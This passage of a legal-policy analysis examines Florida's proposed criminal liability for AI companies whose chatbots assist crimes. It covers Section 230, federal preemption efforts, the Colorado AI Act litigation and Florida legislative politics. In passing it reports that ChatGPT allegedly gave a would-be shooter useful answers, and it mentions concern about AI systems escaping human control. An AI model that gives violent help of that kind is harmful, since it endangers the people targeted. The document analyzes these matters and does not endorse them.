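An exception to Section 230 for AI would help Florida only if it covered state criminal charges, as the 2018 trafficking exception does. Full repeal would help more, but it would also remove protection from every website that hosts users' posts. Brannon and Holmes (2024), in *Section 230*, an overview for the Congressional Research Service, write that the First Amendment might still block some claims after a repeal, though it probably protects companies less than Section 230 does. The GUARD Act, which doesn't require amending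 Section 230, is more likely to matter soon.

### How large an obstacle is it?

For the murder cases, Section 230 is probably a smaller problem for Uthmeier than the mental element or the First Amendment. Backpage's defense worked because its customers had written the ads, whereas Uthmeier's complaint is about what ChatGPT itself told people. The medical part of his plan is even less vulnerable to a Section 230 defense, since the alleged offense there is the chatbot's own advice.

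Fraud prosecutions would be riskier for the state under Section 230. Suppose a thief uploads a recording of a young man's voice, types a message saying he is in jail and needs bail money, and has an AI tool read it to the man's grandmother in that voice. Because the thief wrote the lie, the company would say it had provided a neutral tool, like a word processor. Florida could answer that the cloned voice makes the lie believable and so contributes materially to the fraud. Courts could easily disagree, and a law that covered scams in general terms would make that dispute likely.

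Section 230 gives the strongest protection to companies on the periphery of the proposal, such as app stores and social media firms. An app store that distributes a chatbot writes none of its answers, so the word "distributes" could make part of the law unenforceable. Uthmeier's idea of including social media firms could create the same problem. *Section 230 After '@Grok Is This True?'* (Villanueva, 2026) discusses X, where users post fake war videos and then ask the site's own chatbot, Grok, whether they are real. Section 230 ordinarily protects X from liability for the videos, but X is much more exposed to liability for Grok's replies, and a Florida statute would have to distinguish between the two.

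How courts would apply Section 230 to a duty to report dangerous users is harder to predict. OpenAI would argue that the duty punishes it for how it handles what users write. But courts ask whether a duty comes from the defendant's role as a publisher, and a company can call the police about a message without publishing, editing or removing anything.

Drafters can avoid most of these problems by limiting the offense to help that the company's own software generated and excluding material that a user or another website supplied. They could also punish a company's own conduct, such as switching off a safeguard it knew was needed, which resembles the deception that Brown let prosecutors pursue. Simply describing the offense as the company's own misconduct would not be enough. California described its case against the Backpage executives that way, and Bowman dismissed the charges because he could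 find nothing illegal in the case without the words of the ads.

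## Federal efforts to override state AI laws: the 2025 executive order and Colorado

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which told federal officials to sue states over their AI laws, withhold money from those states and draft a federal law to override the state laws. A year later, Congress had not passed such a law. The Justice Department's first case, against Colorado, had produced no ruling on whether the state's law was valid, because Colorado repealed the law first.

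### What the order directs

Trump gave three main reasons for the order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). He said that fifty sets of state rules make compliance difficult, especially for start-ups. He also said that some states make companies build ideological bias into their models, citing a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination," and that some regulate business beyond their own borders.

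The executive order gave the U.S. attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force, whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with a "minimally burdensome" national policy. To get a law struck down, the task force has to show that it is illegal, not just that it conflicts with the president's policy. It could argue, for example, that the law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce or that existing federal regulations preempt it.

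The order also uses federal funding to put pressure on states. The Commerce Department had 90 days to identify "onerous" state AI laws, and states that have them are to lose part of their funding from BEAD, a federal broadband program. Other agencies were to consider giving discretionary grants only to states that have no conflicting AI law or that sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while they receive the money. That last condition could matter a good deal to Florida, which might have a valid criminal statute but be unable to enforce it during the grant period.

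Finally, Trump told two advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state AI laws. He told them not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data centers or the state's own use of AI. These exceptions apply only to the draft, so the order doesn't stop the task force from suing over a child-safety law or the Commerce Department from calling one onerous. The child-safety exception would also be little help in a case like the Florida State University shooting, since Ikner was 20 and both men who died were adults.

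### Why an order does not displace state law

The Constitution makes federal law supreme over state law, which is the basis for ordinary preemption. Congress can expressly forbid states to regulate something, or regulate a field so thoroughly that states have no room to act. A state law is also preempted if nobody could obey both it and a federal law, or if it obstructs Congress's purpose. Courts generally assume that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers unless it made that clear, and punishing violent crime is among the most traditional of those powers.

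An executive order mainly instructs the president's own officials. The Supreme Court made a similar point in *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), when it let Kansas prosecute unauthorized immigrants who had used other people's Social Security numbers to get jobs. The Court wrote that the Constitution gives priority to federal laws, "not the criminal law enforcement priorities or preferences of federal officers." Florida could quote that sentence if OpenAI argued in state court that a prosecution conflicted with Trump's AI policy.

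A federal agency can preempt state law, but only by using power that Congress gave it. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted on 1 July 2026 to seek comment on a policy statement that treats a law like Colorado's as "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme." EPIC, a privacy group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law. EPIC's claim may be too broad, since a valid federal regulation can override a state law, but a policy statement isn't a regulation.

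Trump asked the FTC to address state laws that make AI models alter truthful answers, on the theory that such laws force companies to deceive people. That theory probably wouldn't apply to Florida's plan, because a chatbot that refuses to tell a would-be gunman when a building is busiest is withholding a fact, not deceiving him.

OpenAI could still rely on federal statutes that already exist, such as Section 230.

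### What Congress has tried

Congress first seriously tried to override state AI laws in the 2025 budget bill. The House voted to bar states for ten years from enforcing most laws regulating AI, but it exempted provisions that carry criminal penalties, so the moratorium would not have blocked Uthmeier's plan. Forty state attorneys general opposed the moratorium, according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

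That November, Trump declared that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung, 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). Republican leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defense bill but gave up, and Trump signed his order the following week.

The recommendations the order called for came out in March 2026 and pose the greatest federal threat to Uthmeier's proposal. The White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) urges Congress not to let states "penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models," which closely describes his proposal. But the framework would also let states enforce "laws of general applicability" against AI developers, including laws to protect children, prevent fraud and protect consumers. The law firm Alston & Bird found it unclear how far the line about third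 parties reaches.

A plausible way to reconcile the two is to ask whether the law singles out AI companies. Florida's rule on principals applies to everyone and punishes people for their own help with a crime, so it would probably survive. A new offense that applied only to chatbot companies, and only after a user had committed a crime, would be much less likely to survive. The fraud part of Uthmeier's plan might have a better chance than the part about murder, because the framework mentions fraud laws by name. *White House Releases a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Crossan, Franco and Serafino, 2026) notes that the recommendations are nonbinding.

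In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would have preempted some state AI laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026)). The draft, called the Great American AI Act, would have barred states from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model" but still let them regulate what happens once a model is in use, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. ChatGPT answered Ikner well after its release, so the draft would not have preempted a state criminal law based on those answers, though it might have preempted one that made it a crime to train a chatbot badly.

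The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported that Representative Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called federal preemption a "non-starter". On 23 July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, whose sponsors include Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026).

| Attempt | What states could not do | Effect on a Florida chatbot crime | Position in early December 2026 |
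|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, 2025 | Enforce most laws regulating AI | None, because criminal penalties were exempt | Removed by the Senate |
| White House framework, March 2026 | Regulate AI development, or penalize developers for other people's crimes | Probably blocks an offense limited to AI companies | Recommendation to Congress |
| Great American AI Act, June 2026 | Regulate the development of AI models, for three years | Allows a crime based on a chatbot's answers, but perhaps not one based on its training | Discussion draft |
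| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Impose new duties on developers in three areas of catastrophic risk | Allows most versions, but perhaps not a duty to report incidents | In committee |

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the bill targets state laws on catastrophic risk, such as those in California, New York and Illinois. The bill's threshold for catastrophic risk is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Florida State shooting was far below that threshold, so a law about such shootings would mostly be outside the bill's scope.

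A duty to report dangerous users is less safe from federal preemption. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would bar states from making developers report certain incidents, including a "material failure of a safety mitigation," for which it sets no minimum number of deaths. If Florida required OpenAI to tell the police whenever a user got violent advice past ChatGPT's safeguards, the company could argue that the bill blocked the requirement. A court might well reject this argument because the bill focuses on catastrophes, but the drafters could prevent it by adding a few words.

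The bill will expire in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. Democrats will then control the House, and Broadband Breakfast reported that Trahan now favors "floor preemption", which would let state laws stand if they are more protective than the federal one. Jung thinks preemption needs a bipartisan compromise, which makes a sweeping ban on state AI laws look unlikely. Uthmeier, a Republican, may therefore find a Democratic House less of a threat to his law than the Republican White House.

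### The challenge to Colorado's AI Act

Colorado's AI Act, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, was due to take effect on 30 June 2026. It covered AI used in important decisions such as lending, hiring and school admissions, and required developers of "high-risk" systems to use "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, on 9 April.

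The complaint raised six constitutional claims, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill* (2026). Besides free speech and equal protection, xAI argued that the law exceeded a state's power over interstate commerce by regulating work done entirely outside Colorado, noting that it was based in California and had no Colorado offices (Baker Botts, *xAI Sues to Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date*). xAI also called the law vague, saying that it did not define terms such as "historical discrimination" and that this "invites arbitrary enforcement" by the attorney general (Mealey's, *XAI Sues Colorado AG To Halt State's AI Act*).

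The Justice Department moved to join the case on 24 April, its first intervention in a challenge to a state's AI rules, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Trump's order had suggested interstate commerce and preemption as grounds for such suits, but the Justice Department (2026) announced an equal protection claim. It objected that the law required companies to prevent unintentional differences between racial groups or between the sexes, while exempting discrimination meant to increase diversity.

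Three days later, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung suspended enforcement. His order barred Colorado from investigating or penalizing violations that occurred before a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction, or in the 14 days after it. All three parties had asked for the order, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). Chung did not decide whether the law was constitutional.

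On 14 May Polis signed a replacement law that dropped the duty of reasonable care and the requirements for risk-management programs and impact assessments. According to Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules*, the new law focuses on notifying people when an automated system has contributed to a decision against them. EPIC noted that the change might make some or all of the claims moot.

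Colorado's Democrats had doubts about the law from the start. Polis expressed "reservations" when he signed it, and xAI quoted him approvingly in its complaint, along with similar concerns from five other leading Democrats, including Weiser himself (News From The States' *Elon Musk's xAI sues Colorado over AI consumer protection law*). xAI's lawsuit probably sped up a retreat that was already under way. In July, the FTC's proposal still singled out the repealed law (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

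Colorado also continued to regulate AI. In the same session it passed a Chatbot Safety Act, and both new laws take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). In October the state was still revising its rules for them. Officials said they would focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw criticized this promise in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026) because it would not bind the state later.

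### What carries over to a criminal law

The Justice Department's claim in the Colorado case does not apply to Florida's plan, which does not concern race or diversity, so the federal government would need a different argument. A suit against Florida could repeat xAI's claims about speech, vagueness and interstate commerce, but no court has ruled on them in the Colorado case, so neither side could cite it as precedent.

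The timing of xAI's suit would be easier for OpenAI to copy, since it could sue before a Florida law took effect. After Uthmeier's speeches, OpenAI would have little trouble showing that it faced a real threat of prosecution. It would have an even better reason than xAI to seek a pause, because otherwise it would have to risk a conviction to test the law.

However, a pause in enforcement might be harder to arrange in Florida. Only Colorado's attorney general could enforce the AI Act, so his agreement was enough. Florida also has 20 elected state attorneys, who bring most of its criminal cases. Unless the Legislature gave the Office of Statewide Prosecution sole authority to prosecute the new crime, OpenAI might have to sue all of them or persuade each one to wait.

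Uthmeier also seems much less likely than Weiser to agree to a pause, because he would be defending his own idea, while Weiser was defending a law he had criticized.

### One state's rules for a national service

The Constitution gives Congress power over commerce among the states. Courts have long inferred from this that a state can't unduly interfere with that commerce, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject. This limit, known as the dormant Commerce Clause, mainly stops states from favoring local businesses over out-of-state ones, which Florida's plan would not do. OpenAI would have to argue instead that the law effectively sets rules for the whole country.

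The Supreme Court considered a similar argument in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Californians eat about 13% of the country's pork and get nearly all of it from other states. Farmers in states like Iowa would have to rebuild their barns, and the pork producers argued that a state law with so much practical effect in other states was almost automatically invalid.

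All nine justices rejected that rule, and the Court upheld the dismissal of the suit. Justice Gorsuch wrote that companies selling in several states "must normally comply with the laws of those various States." Florida could argue that OpenAI likewise must obey its criminal law when serving customers there. OpenAI might choose to change ChatGPT everywhere because that is cheaper than running a separate Florida version, but the pork producers faced the same choice and their suit still failed.

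OpenAI would have two replies. First, *Ross* left some room for challenges to a law that directly regulates transactions with no connection to the state. Second, most of the justices thought courts could still sometimes strike down a law whose burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. They disagreed about how to do this, and five justices thought the pork producers had plausibly alleged a substantial burden. But the second reply would probably fail against a law limited to serious violence, because preventing murder is a much weightier benefit than larger pens for pigs.

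The penalties may be easier to challenge in court than the crime itself. If a Florida judge delayed a new model's launch until a monitor approved it, people in Oregon would have to wait too, even though Oregon had never passed such a law. The judge could avoid most of this problem by delaying the launch only in Florida. A fine based on worldwide revenue would also invite a challenge. In *BMW v. Gore* (1996), the Supreme Court held that Alabama could not use punitive damages to change a carmaker's lawful conduct in other states. A fine based on Florida revenue would be smaller but easier to defend.

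### A narrow crime and a broad one

Florida could write a narrow offense for companies that recklessly let a chatbot they run in the state give specific help with a killing to a user there who has revealed that purpose. No federal measure in force in December 2026 would clearly block such an offense, and neither would the FRONTIER Act. The offense would probably survive a Commerce Clause challenge because it concerns a service provided in the state. The main legal risk is the White House's language about third parties, if Congress enacted it. Florida could lower that risk by making the crime the company's own recklessness. But if the state still had to prove that a user committed or attempted a crime, OpenAI would argue that Florida was punishing it for what the user did.

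A broad offense would cover any company that owns, controls or distributes a chatbot that participates in any crime. It could apply to a developer in another state that published a model's weights and never did business in Florida. That would bring the offense much closer to the direct regulation of outsiders that *Ross* left open to challenge. The offense would also be more vulnerable to any federal ban on regulating AI development, because such a developer controlled only how it built the model.

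Florida might try to avoid a federal override by writing a law that doesn't mention AI. Several federal proposals protect state laws that apply to everyone, so Florida could make it a crime for any business to recklessly give specific help to a killer. But that law would also apply to publishers, librarians and gun instructors, which would make it harder to defend under the First Amendment. Florida's existing law on principals avoids both problems, but it requires intent, which prosecutors would struggle to prove against OpenAI.

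### One national rule or fifty

Supporters of a national standard can point out that states criminalize different conduct. Growing a few cannabis plants at home is legal in Colorado and a felony in Florida. Under the broad offense, a chatbot that told someone in Miami how to grow cannabis could expose its maker to prosecution, even though the same answer would be harmless in Denver. A cautious company might refuse the question everywhere, so a Florida law that Coloradans had no vote on would limit the answers they get. Start-ups, unlike large companies, also can't afford lawyers in 50 states.

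This argument for uniformity is much weaker for murder, which is a crime in every state. A company doesn't need 50 versions of a chatbot to avoid helping people who say they want to kill someone. States could still require different mental states and set different penalties, but companies already face such differences under 50 different manslaughter laws. The argument is stronger for rules on how developers train and test their models, because a developer generally trains a model once for the whole country.

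The best argument for state action is that Congress has not supplied an alternative. It has spent more than a year debating how to stop states from regulating AI, but has passed neither a general preemption law nor the new crimes proposed in the GUARD Act. States also prosecute most murders, and one state can try a law that others later copy or avoid. If Congress eventually writes a national rule on chatbots that help killers, a narrow Florida statute would give it some evidence about whether such a rule works. Until then, preempting the statute would leave only laws written for human accomplices.

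## The proposal's prospects in the Florida Legislature: the AI Bill of Rights

The Florida House let a milder chatbot bill die before Uthmeier announced his plan in September 2026. Senate Bill 482, the "AI Bill of Rights" that Governor Ron DeSantis wanted, would have imposed civil penalties on companies but no criminal ones. The House speaker who opposed it has left the post, and his successor wants the state to act on AI quickly. That should help Uthmeier, although the new speaker has talked more about AI escaping human control than about chatbots helping gunmen.

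### What Senate Bill 482 would have done

Senator Tom Leek sponsored the bill, and the Senate's Commerce and Tourism Committee approved it in January 2026. The amended text, the Florida Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights* (2026), is 33 pages long and also covers foreign-owned contractors, AI in classrooms and computer-generated likenesses of real people. The table lists its main duties for AI companies, all of which Uthmeier's office would have enforced.

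| Duty | Who would have had it | State of mind | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get a parent's consent before a minor opens an account, give the parent controls, and take reasonable steps to keep sexual material from minors | Platforms that offer companion chatbots | Knowledge or recklessness | $50,000 per violation |
| Tell users at the start of a conversation, and every hour, that they are not talking to a person | Anyone who makes a bot available in Florida | None stated | $50,000 per violation |
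| Not sell or disclose users' personal information unless it no longer identifies them | Companies that make or use AI | None stated | $50,000 per violation |

A minor could also have sued a companion chatbot platform for up to $10,000, and a company with a consistent pattern of knowing or reckless violations could have faced punitive damages.

The $50,000 maximum is five times what Florida can seek for each willful violation in its suit against OpenAI. But the bill's rules on minors would have applied to ChatGPT only if it counted as a companion chatbot. The bill defined companion chatbots partly by their ability to meet a user's "social needs" and ask emotional questions without prompting, and OpenAI would probably have disputed that ChatGPT fit the definition.

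The bill would have done almost nothing to prevent the Florida State University shooting. Ikner was 20, so the rules on minors would not have applied to him, and an hourly reminder that ChatGPT isn't human probably would not have stopped him. The bill might have made a difference if a 16-year-old had sent the same messages, which repeatedly discussed suicide, to a companion chatbot. A parent who had consented to the account could have read the conversations. The company would also have had to notify the parent, but not the police, if the child expressed "a desire or an intent to engage in harm to self or others."

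The bill came closest to Uthmeier's plan in its list of residents' rights, which included protection from crimes such as fraud and stalking whether or not the criminal used AI. But under the next subsection, the list created no new rights, so it would not have let anyone prosecute a chatbot company.

If a witness in a civil investigation under the bill refused to answer for fear of self-incrimination, Uthmeier's office could have asked a court to order the testimony. Prosecutors then could not have used that testimony, or evidence derived from it, against the witness, except in a perjury case. This would have helped the state find out what OpenAI's employees knew, but it could have made it harder to prosecute an executive. If lawmakers revive the bill alongside a new crime, Uthmeier's civil and criminal lawyers will need to agree on whom to question before they ask for such an order.

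### Why the House let it die

The bill stalled in the House under Speaker Daniel Perez, who preferred to let President Trump and the federal government set the rules, according to Focal News' *Florida Legislature Opens New Term With Affordability and AI Warnings* (2026). Jax Today reported that Perez objected to DeSantis "diminishing the president's opinion" on AI and didn't think states should be involved in national technology policy. A companion bill in the House stalled too. A Florida governor can call a special session but can't make lawmakers vote, and the House again refused to take up the subject during one in April 2026.

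Perez's position was a political choice, since no federal law required Florida to wait. Even Trump's December 2025 order told his advisers not to propose overriding state laws on child safety, and child safety was a large part of Senate Bill 482. Perez and DeSantis had also fought over immigration and taxes in 2025, so their disagreement about AI may not have been the only reason the bill failed.

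Anyone who shared Perez's view would have an even stronger reason to block Uthmeier's plan. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress let states protect children but not let them punish AI developers for other people's crimes. Uthmeier therefore needs Republicans to disagree with Trump more directly than DeSantis did.

The House was willing to pass some AI legislation under Perez, and voted unanimously for HB 1159, the bill on computer-generated child sexual abuse material. But that bill punished individuals for conduct almost everyone condemns, so the vote is weak evidence that the House would support criminal penalties for AI companies.

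### The new leaders

The Legislature opened its new term on 17 November 2026. In his first speech as speaker, Sam Garrison, a Republican from Fleming Island, called on the House to treat AI as an urgent problem. *Affordability, AI on agenda as legislature starts new term* (Rohrer and Goñi-Lessan, 2026) contrasted this with the previous two years, when the House had deferred to Washington.

Garrison was mainly worried about AI systems that improve themselves so fast that people can no longer understand or control them. "This is not science fiction," he said, according to Focal News. Uthmeier's plan would do little about that risk, and a legislator worried about it might start with rules on testing powerful models or reporting dangerous incidents. But Garrison has at least rejected the argument that stopped Senate Bill 482, which was that AI regulation should be left to the federal government.

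He also announced an Advanced Technology & Digital Security Committee to examine AI. It is presumably one of the two new standing committees he had described to members in a 5 November memo without naming their chairs (Sexton, 2026, *Incoming Florida House speaker recreates committee to eye public corruption*). The choice of chair matters because a chair can usually kill a bill by never scheduling it.

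The new Senate president, Jim Boyd, a Republican from Bradenton, put the cost of living at the top of his agenda. *Affordability, artificial intelligence and more* (Soule, 2026) lists AI among the two leaders' priorities for the next two years, along with affordability, education and the environment. The Senate was more receptive to DeSantis's bill than the House, so Boyd may not need much persuading to regulate chatbots, though that doesn't mean he would support prosecuting the companies.

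Fiscal issues will take up much of both leaders' time. In November voters approved Amendment 3, which will raise the homestead exemption (the part of a home's value exempt from property tax) from $50,000 to $150,000 in 2027 and $250,000 in 2028. Garrison estimated that local governments would lose $12 billion and called the loss the state's biggest fiscal challenge in a generation. Lawmakers also expect a special session on the amendment. Creating a chatbot crime would cost the state very little by comparison, especially if the company paid for its own monitor, but the proposal would still compete for hearings and floor time.

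### The November elections

Uthmeier, whom DeSantis had appointed, won a four-year term on 3 November by defeating the Democrat Jose Javier Rodriguez (Brutus and Staletovich (2026), in *In Palm Beach County, Republican James Uthmeier celebrates victory in Attorney General*). If his plan fails in 2027, he will have three more regular sessions to try again. His win is weak evidence of what voters think of the plan, because they had many other reasons to support or oppose him. Payne (2026), in *Florida attorney general keeps seat he was appointed to, despite scandal*, describes him as an aggressive culture warrior who had clashed with organizations from the NFL to Planned Parenthood.

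Term limits barred DeSantis from running again. Byron Donalds, a Republican congressman whom Trump supported, won the governor's race with 50% of the vote to Democrat David Jolly's 48.7% (Commander, 2026, *Byron Donalds’ Florida Transition Team Picks Ahead of Governor Inauguration*). He takes office in January 2027. Uthmeier will therefore lose a governor who had made AI one of his main causes.

Donalds may still be receptive. On 1 June 2026, the day Florida sued OpenAI, he broke with Trump over who should regulate AI, according to Latin Times' *Trump's Pick for Florida Governor Byron Donalds Breaks With Him on AI* (2026). However, the agenda he gave Commander in December covered affordability, young people, economic opportunity and "common-sense governance", with no mention of AI. He could also accept a state role in regulating AI and still think that convicting a company of taking part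 in murder goes too far.

### From a draft to a law

The attorney general is not a member of the Legislature, so Uthmeier needs a senator and a representative to sponsor his plan. Under Florida's constitution, the 2027 regular session begins on 2 March and lasts 60 days, so it ends on 30 April unless lawmakers extend it. The table shows the steps a bill must pass to become law.

| Step | When | What could stop the plan |
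|---|---|---|
| Drafting and filing in each chamber | Before the session, or by the filing deadline | No sponsor, or no agreement on the mental element |
| Committee hearings | In the weeks before the session and during it | A chair who does not schedule the bill |
| Floor readings and votes in both chambers | 2 March to 30 April | Too few votes, or no time |
| Agreement on identical text | By 30 April | A dispute over wording, such as recklessness or intent |
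| The governor's decision | Within 7 days of receiving the bill, or 15 if the Legislature has adjourned | A veto |

The constitution normally requires each chamber to read a bill on three separate days. Two-thirds of the members voting can waive that rule, and the same share in each chamber can override a veto. Democrats now hold 50 of the House's 120 seats, their largest caucus in decades. If Republicans hold the other 70 and everyone votes, they can pass a bill without Democratic votes but are 10 short of two-thirds. Uthmeier's plan would fail if every Democrat and ten Republicans voted against it.

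The filing deadline may come earlier than usual. In recent years it has been noon on the first day of the session for most bills. In November, the House considered new rules that would set earlier deadlines and let members rewrite and pass a bill on the same day. Gallop Franklin, a Tallahassee Democrat, objected that constituents' needs "do not follow our legislative calendar," Focal News reported. Same-day rewriting would be particularly risky for a bill creating a chatbot crime, because opponents might not have time to notice a small change that affects which companies a jury could convict, such as replacing "knowingly" with "recklessly" or using neither word.

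A bill that creates a crime would normally also go to a criminal justice committee. That extra hearing gives opponents another chance to stop the bill, but the committee's members are likely to ask what prosecutors would have to prove, which Uthmeier's announcement left open. The new technology committee could examine how chatbots work.

The Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026), which staff wrote for the first hearing on Senate Bill 482, puts ChatGPT in a class of systems that "can do nothing more than what they are programmed to do." Its source for that classification is a 2019 article, published three years before ChatGPT came out. No programmer wrote ChatGPT's answer about the student union. If the description were right, though, that answer would be good evidence of what OpenAI wanted, so a legislator who relied on the analysis could easily think that intent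 would be simple to prove.

Sponsors could also add the new crime to a revived AI Bill of Rights. Florida's constitution limits each law to one subject and matters properly connected with it, but a bill about AI companies could probably include both civil and criminal penalties. Combining the two would save time, and lawmakers who wanted the protections for children might accept the criminal penalties to get them. But the whole bill could fail if companies that would have tolerated hourly notices fought the criminal penalties.

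The older bill's definitions would need work before anyone used them in a criminal law. Its definition of "artificial intelligence technology company" includes any business that "implements" AI, which could cover a dentist who uses automated scheduling. It defines an "operator" as anyone who owns, operates or "otherwise makes available" a bot, which could cover app stores, as could the word "distributes" in Uthmeier's plan.

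The bill's mental element would be more useful to copy. Under the bill, a company owed a $50,000 civil penalty only if it knowingly or recklessly violated the rules on companion chatbots and minors. If Uthmeier's law required less than recklessness, the state could convict a company of a crime with less proof of fault than the Senate bill required for a civil penalty.

Even if the Legislature passes the plan in 2027, it won't apply to the shooting that inspired it. The U.S. Constitution bars states from punishing conduct that was not a crime when it happened, and ChatGPT answered Ikner in April 2025. Prosecutors could charge OpenAI over that shooting only under the laws in force at the time. Lawmakers should say so during the debate, because the victims' families might otherwise expect the new law to help their case.

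### Regulation and prosecution have different supporters

AI regulation has many supporters in Florida, but much of that support comes from people who want something other than what Uthmeier proposed. DeSantis wanted consumer protections. Parents such as Megan Garcia have focused on how companies design products for children. Garrison wants the state to prepare for systems that people can't control. Someone could agree with all three and still think a company whose chatbot gives a dangerous answer should pay damages rather than face a murder-related charge.

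The police have been closer to Uthmeier. Mark Glass, the head of the Florida Department of Law Enforcement, appeared with him in Tampa. The state's 20 elected prosecutors might bring many of the cases, unless the Legislature gave them all to Uthmeier's statewide office, but a murder trial against a company with OpenAI's lawyers could use up a small office's budget. Even under a recklessness standard, such a trial would involve years of internal records and expert testimony about how a model works.

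Civil-liberties groups would likely oppose the proposal. The EFF's objections to the GUARD Act and FIRE's free-speech concerns in Garcia's case apply at least as strongly to a state law under which a company could be convicted for what its chatbot says. Both groups would probably object less to a law limited to cases where the user had clearly said they wanted to kill someone.

The AI industry is divided over how to regulate AI, and its rival political committees spent heavily in Florida in 2026 to influence Donalds, according to *Rival AI PACs Spend Big in Florida to Sway Trump's Governor Pick* (Birnbaum, 2026). Even the pro-regulation side may not support Uthmeier's proposal, because a company can welcome safety testing and still oppose a law under which its own test results could help convict it.

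The industry's best tactic may be to support a version of Senate Bill 482, a civil bill, and argue that it makes a new crime unnecessary. Lawmakers could then tell voters they had acted on chatbots without deciding what a company must know or intend before it can be convicted. This is probably the most serious political threat to Uthmeier's plan in 2027, because the Senate has already worked through the bill's 33 pages and the bill's main opponent no longer runs the House.

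Uthmeier's best response would be that the civil bill leaves out adults. Its rules on parental consent and hourly reminders would not have helped Robert Morales or Tiru Chabba. If he wants lawmakers to go further, a short bill limited to reckless help with serious violence would be much easier to defend in committee than one covering every crime. Legislators who voted against it would also have to explain why a company should be free to ignore a known risk that its product will help people commit murder.
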